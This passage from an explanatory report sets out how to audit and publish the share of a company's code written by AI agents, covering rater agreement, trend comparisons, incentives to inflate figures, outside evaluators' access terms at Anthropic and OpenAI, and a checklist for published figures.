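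Agreement about planning will probably be lower. If each rater credits AI with planning 20% of the commits, and the raters agree on 80% of all commits, kappa is only 0.38.

Raters can also agree and both be wrong, because they read the same incomplete logs. To check for this, the team can ask a few engineers to record their screens for a week, then include some of the recorded commits in the sample without telling the raters which ones. The recordings show who wrote the code, so the team can measure the raters' errors as well as their disagreements.

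Auditors can't tell from the logs who devised a plan that was already complete at the first prompt, or whether someone read a design before approving it. They should mark such cases as unknown, because counting them as human would lower the autonomy figure without evidence. Suppose AI wrote 60 of 100 sampled commits. It also planned 12 of those 60, and for another 6 the auditors can't determine who did the planning. The share that AI both planned and wrote could then be anywhere from 12% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

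### Comparing one month with another

A team that wants to report a trend should use the same attribution rule and the same kind of denominator every month. If it has to change the rule, it can apply the new one to the commits it audited earlier, provided it kept the evidence.

It should also repeat the audit, because error rates from one month may be wrong for the next. Suppose an update makes an agent tag 120 of the 150 AI-written commits that previously went untagged. The next month has 620 tagged commits, but AI still writes 600 of the 1,000. If the team reuses its old rates, it will report

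$$620 \times 0.90 + 380 \times 0.30 = 672,$$

or 67%. The seven-point rise comes entirely from the update.

When a measuring tool changes, the team should run the old and new versions on the same commits for at least one month. Suppose the old log-matching system gives 60% for September, and the new one gives 66% for September and 69% for October. The increase from September to October is three points, but a chart that switched systems without the overlap would show nine.

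Agreement between two methods is more reassuring the more the methods differ. Amplifying checked its counts against AgentPack, a dataset of 1.87 million code edits from April to October 2025. AgentPack draws on copies of the codebases' histories, while Amplifying uses GitHub's search. Both put Claude Code first, Codex second and Cursor third, in roughly similar proportions. That supports the search method, but both counts rely on the same public marks, so neither can measure how much work was unmarked.

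Amplifying's estimates for agents that declare their own work can vary by 30–40% between runs, so it saves dated snapshots of its all-time totals and doesn't recalculate old ones. A team with its own Git history can count exactly, but it should still save the list of commits behind each published figure because someone may later rewrite the history.

Switching agents can also change the figure. Amplifying finds that Google's Jules makes about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub's Copilot agent about two. Suppose people make 200 commits a month and agents handle 100 pull requests. If the team moves all agent work from Copilot to Jules, AI's share of commits rises from 50% to 63%, although the number of pull requests stays the same. Reporting pull requests alongside commits would reveal this.

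Measures of oversight have a similar problem, because GitHub counts a review by a bot as a review. A company that adds an AI reviewer to every pull request could therefore reduce its count of unreviewed changes to zero without people reading any more code than before. Amplifying counts a pull request in its sample as human-reviewed only if at least one reviewer is neither the author nor a bot.

Small changes may also be luck. If two months each have a margin of about six points, the margin on the difference between them is

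$$\sqrt{6.1^2 + 6.1^2} \approx 8.6$$

points. A rise from 60% to 66% would be too small to distinguish from no change.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

A high figure for AI authorship can help AI companies sell coding tools. It can also help them attract investors when it appears in a document like Anthropic's share filing. These companies therefore have a reason to prefer an attribution rule that credits more of the work to AI.

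A low figure is useful to a company when a high one could bring new safety duties. The best-documented case concerns the speed of research rather than authorship. Anthropic's August risk report stated more firmly in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research.

The difference does not show why Anthropic chose the firmer wording, and some evidence suggests it was not deliberately downplaying the matter. According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei named the acceleration as his first concern in September, when he called on the industry to slow down.

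Companies can report the AI-written share of their code to investors and an estimate of speed or autonomy to regulators, satisfying both without stating anything false. Readers can guard against this selective reporting by asking for both figures from the same period. In the invented month, a company that published the 60% would also have to publish the 12%.

Staff have incentives too. A manager could easily turn Claude Code's ranking of top users into a target, and people who wanted a better score might write code by hand and ask an agent to commit it. If they did this with 200 of the invented month's untagged commits, the tagged share would rise from 50% to 70%. The audit would reveal this, because the share of tagged commits in which AI did almost nothing would rise from 10% to 36% (250 of 700). The corrected estimate would still be about 60%.

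An audit of authorship can't detect padding. If staff had agents produce another 250 commits that nobody needed, AI really would have written 850 of the 1,250 commits, or 68%. To detect the padding, the team would have to ask which work people would have done without AI, as METR did in its surveys.

Other people hide their AI use, as the Chinese journalists did. The audit of untagged commits should find some of this hidden use, but an engineer who hid it from colleagues may hide it from auditors too. Keeping individual results away from managers would help with both problems.

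### What outsiders need to check a figure

An outside evaluator could repeat the audit if it had the full list of commits, the written rule, the right to choose the sample, the session logs for the sampled commits, and interviews with the people who made those commits. It would also need permission to publish the counts. Evaluators have only recently gained this kind of access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) details the terms for the six METR staff.

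OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers its arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms.

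| Evaluator | Access | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks this was justified |
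| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site with selected models, evaluations and transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

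Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Those terms look the most suitable for an authorship audit, since counts such as "45 of 50 tagged commits" don't seem to fall into any of the categories named as examples. The code itself might fall into one if it revealed a model's architecture.

A broader rule let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of research speed, published in November. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for that work. The October terms would be an improvement if they apply to future assessments of this kind.

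Two of OpenAI's restrictions would cause trouble. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an AI company's researchers may do much of their work with such models. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Interviews are often the only evidence of who planned a piece of work. If 4 of the 12 AI-planned commits in the invented month depended on interviews, and the company refused to confirm them, the auditors could support only

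$$\frac{8}{60} \times 60\% = 8\%$$

instead of 12%. Apollo would at least be free to disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

The OpenAI assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not authorship, so they are useful here mainly as models for an agreement. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

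Evaluators had to negotiate for the freedom they have. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Readers should therefore check which terms applied to an audit before relying on the word "independent".

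Even if one evaluator has good access, everyone else must rely on that evaluator's judgement. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

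Chan and colleagues had already suggested a compromise in which companies could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government officials, and governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Authorship figures should rarely need such protection, because a company can publish the number of tagged commits and the results of an audit without revealing how it trains its models.

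The company also has to state its figure precisely enough for someone to test it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the specific safety claims developers make, and report the result publicly. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) objects that companies don't yet make standardised risk claims that anyone could cleanly verify. "AI wrote 80% of our code" has the same problem. If the figure came with a written rule, a defined body of work and a random audit, an evaluator could draw a new sample and check whether the result fell within the published range.

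EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What a published figure should state

- The attribution rule, the unit, the period and the body of work, including anything left out.
- The original tag or log count, and the size and results of each audit sample.
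- The corrected estimate and its range, with the number of cases that auditors could not settle.
- How often two raters agreed before they discussed their answers.
- The share of work that AI planned as well as wrote, as a separate figure.
- Any change in tools, settings or methods since the last figure, with results from both methods for the overlap.
- Who carried out the audit, who paid for it, and what the company withheld or redacted.
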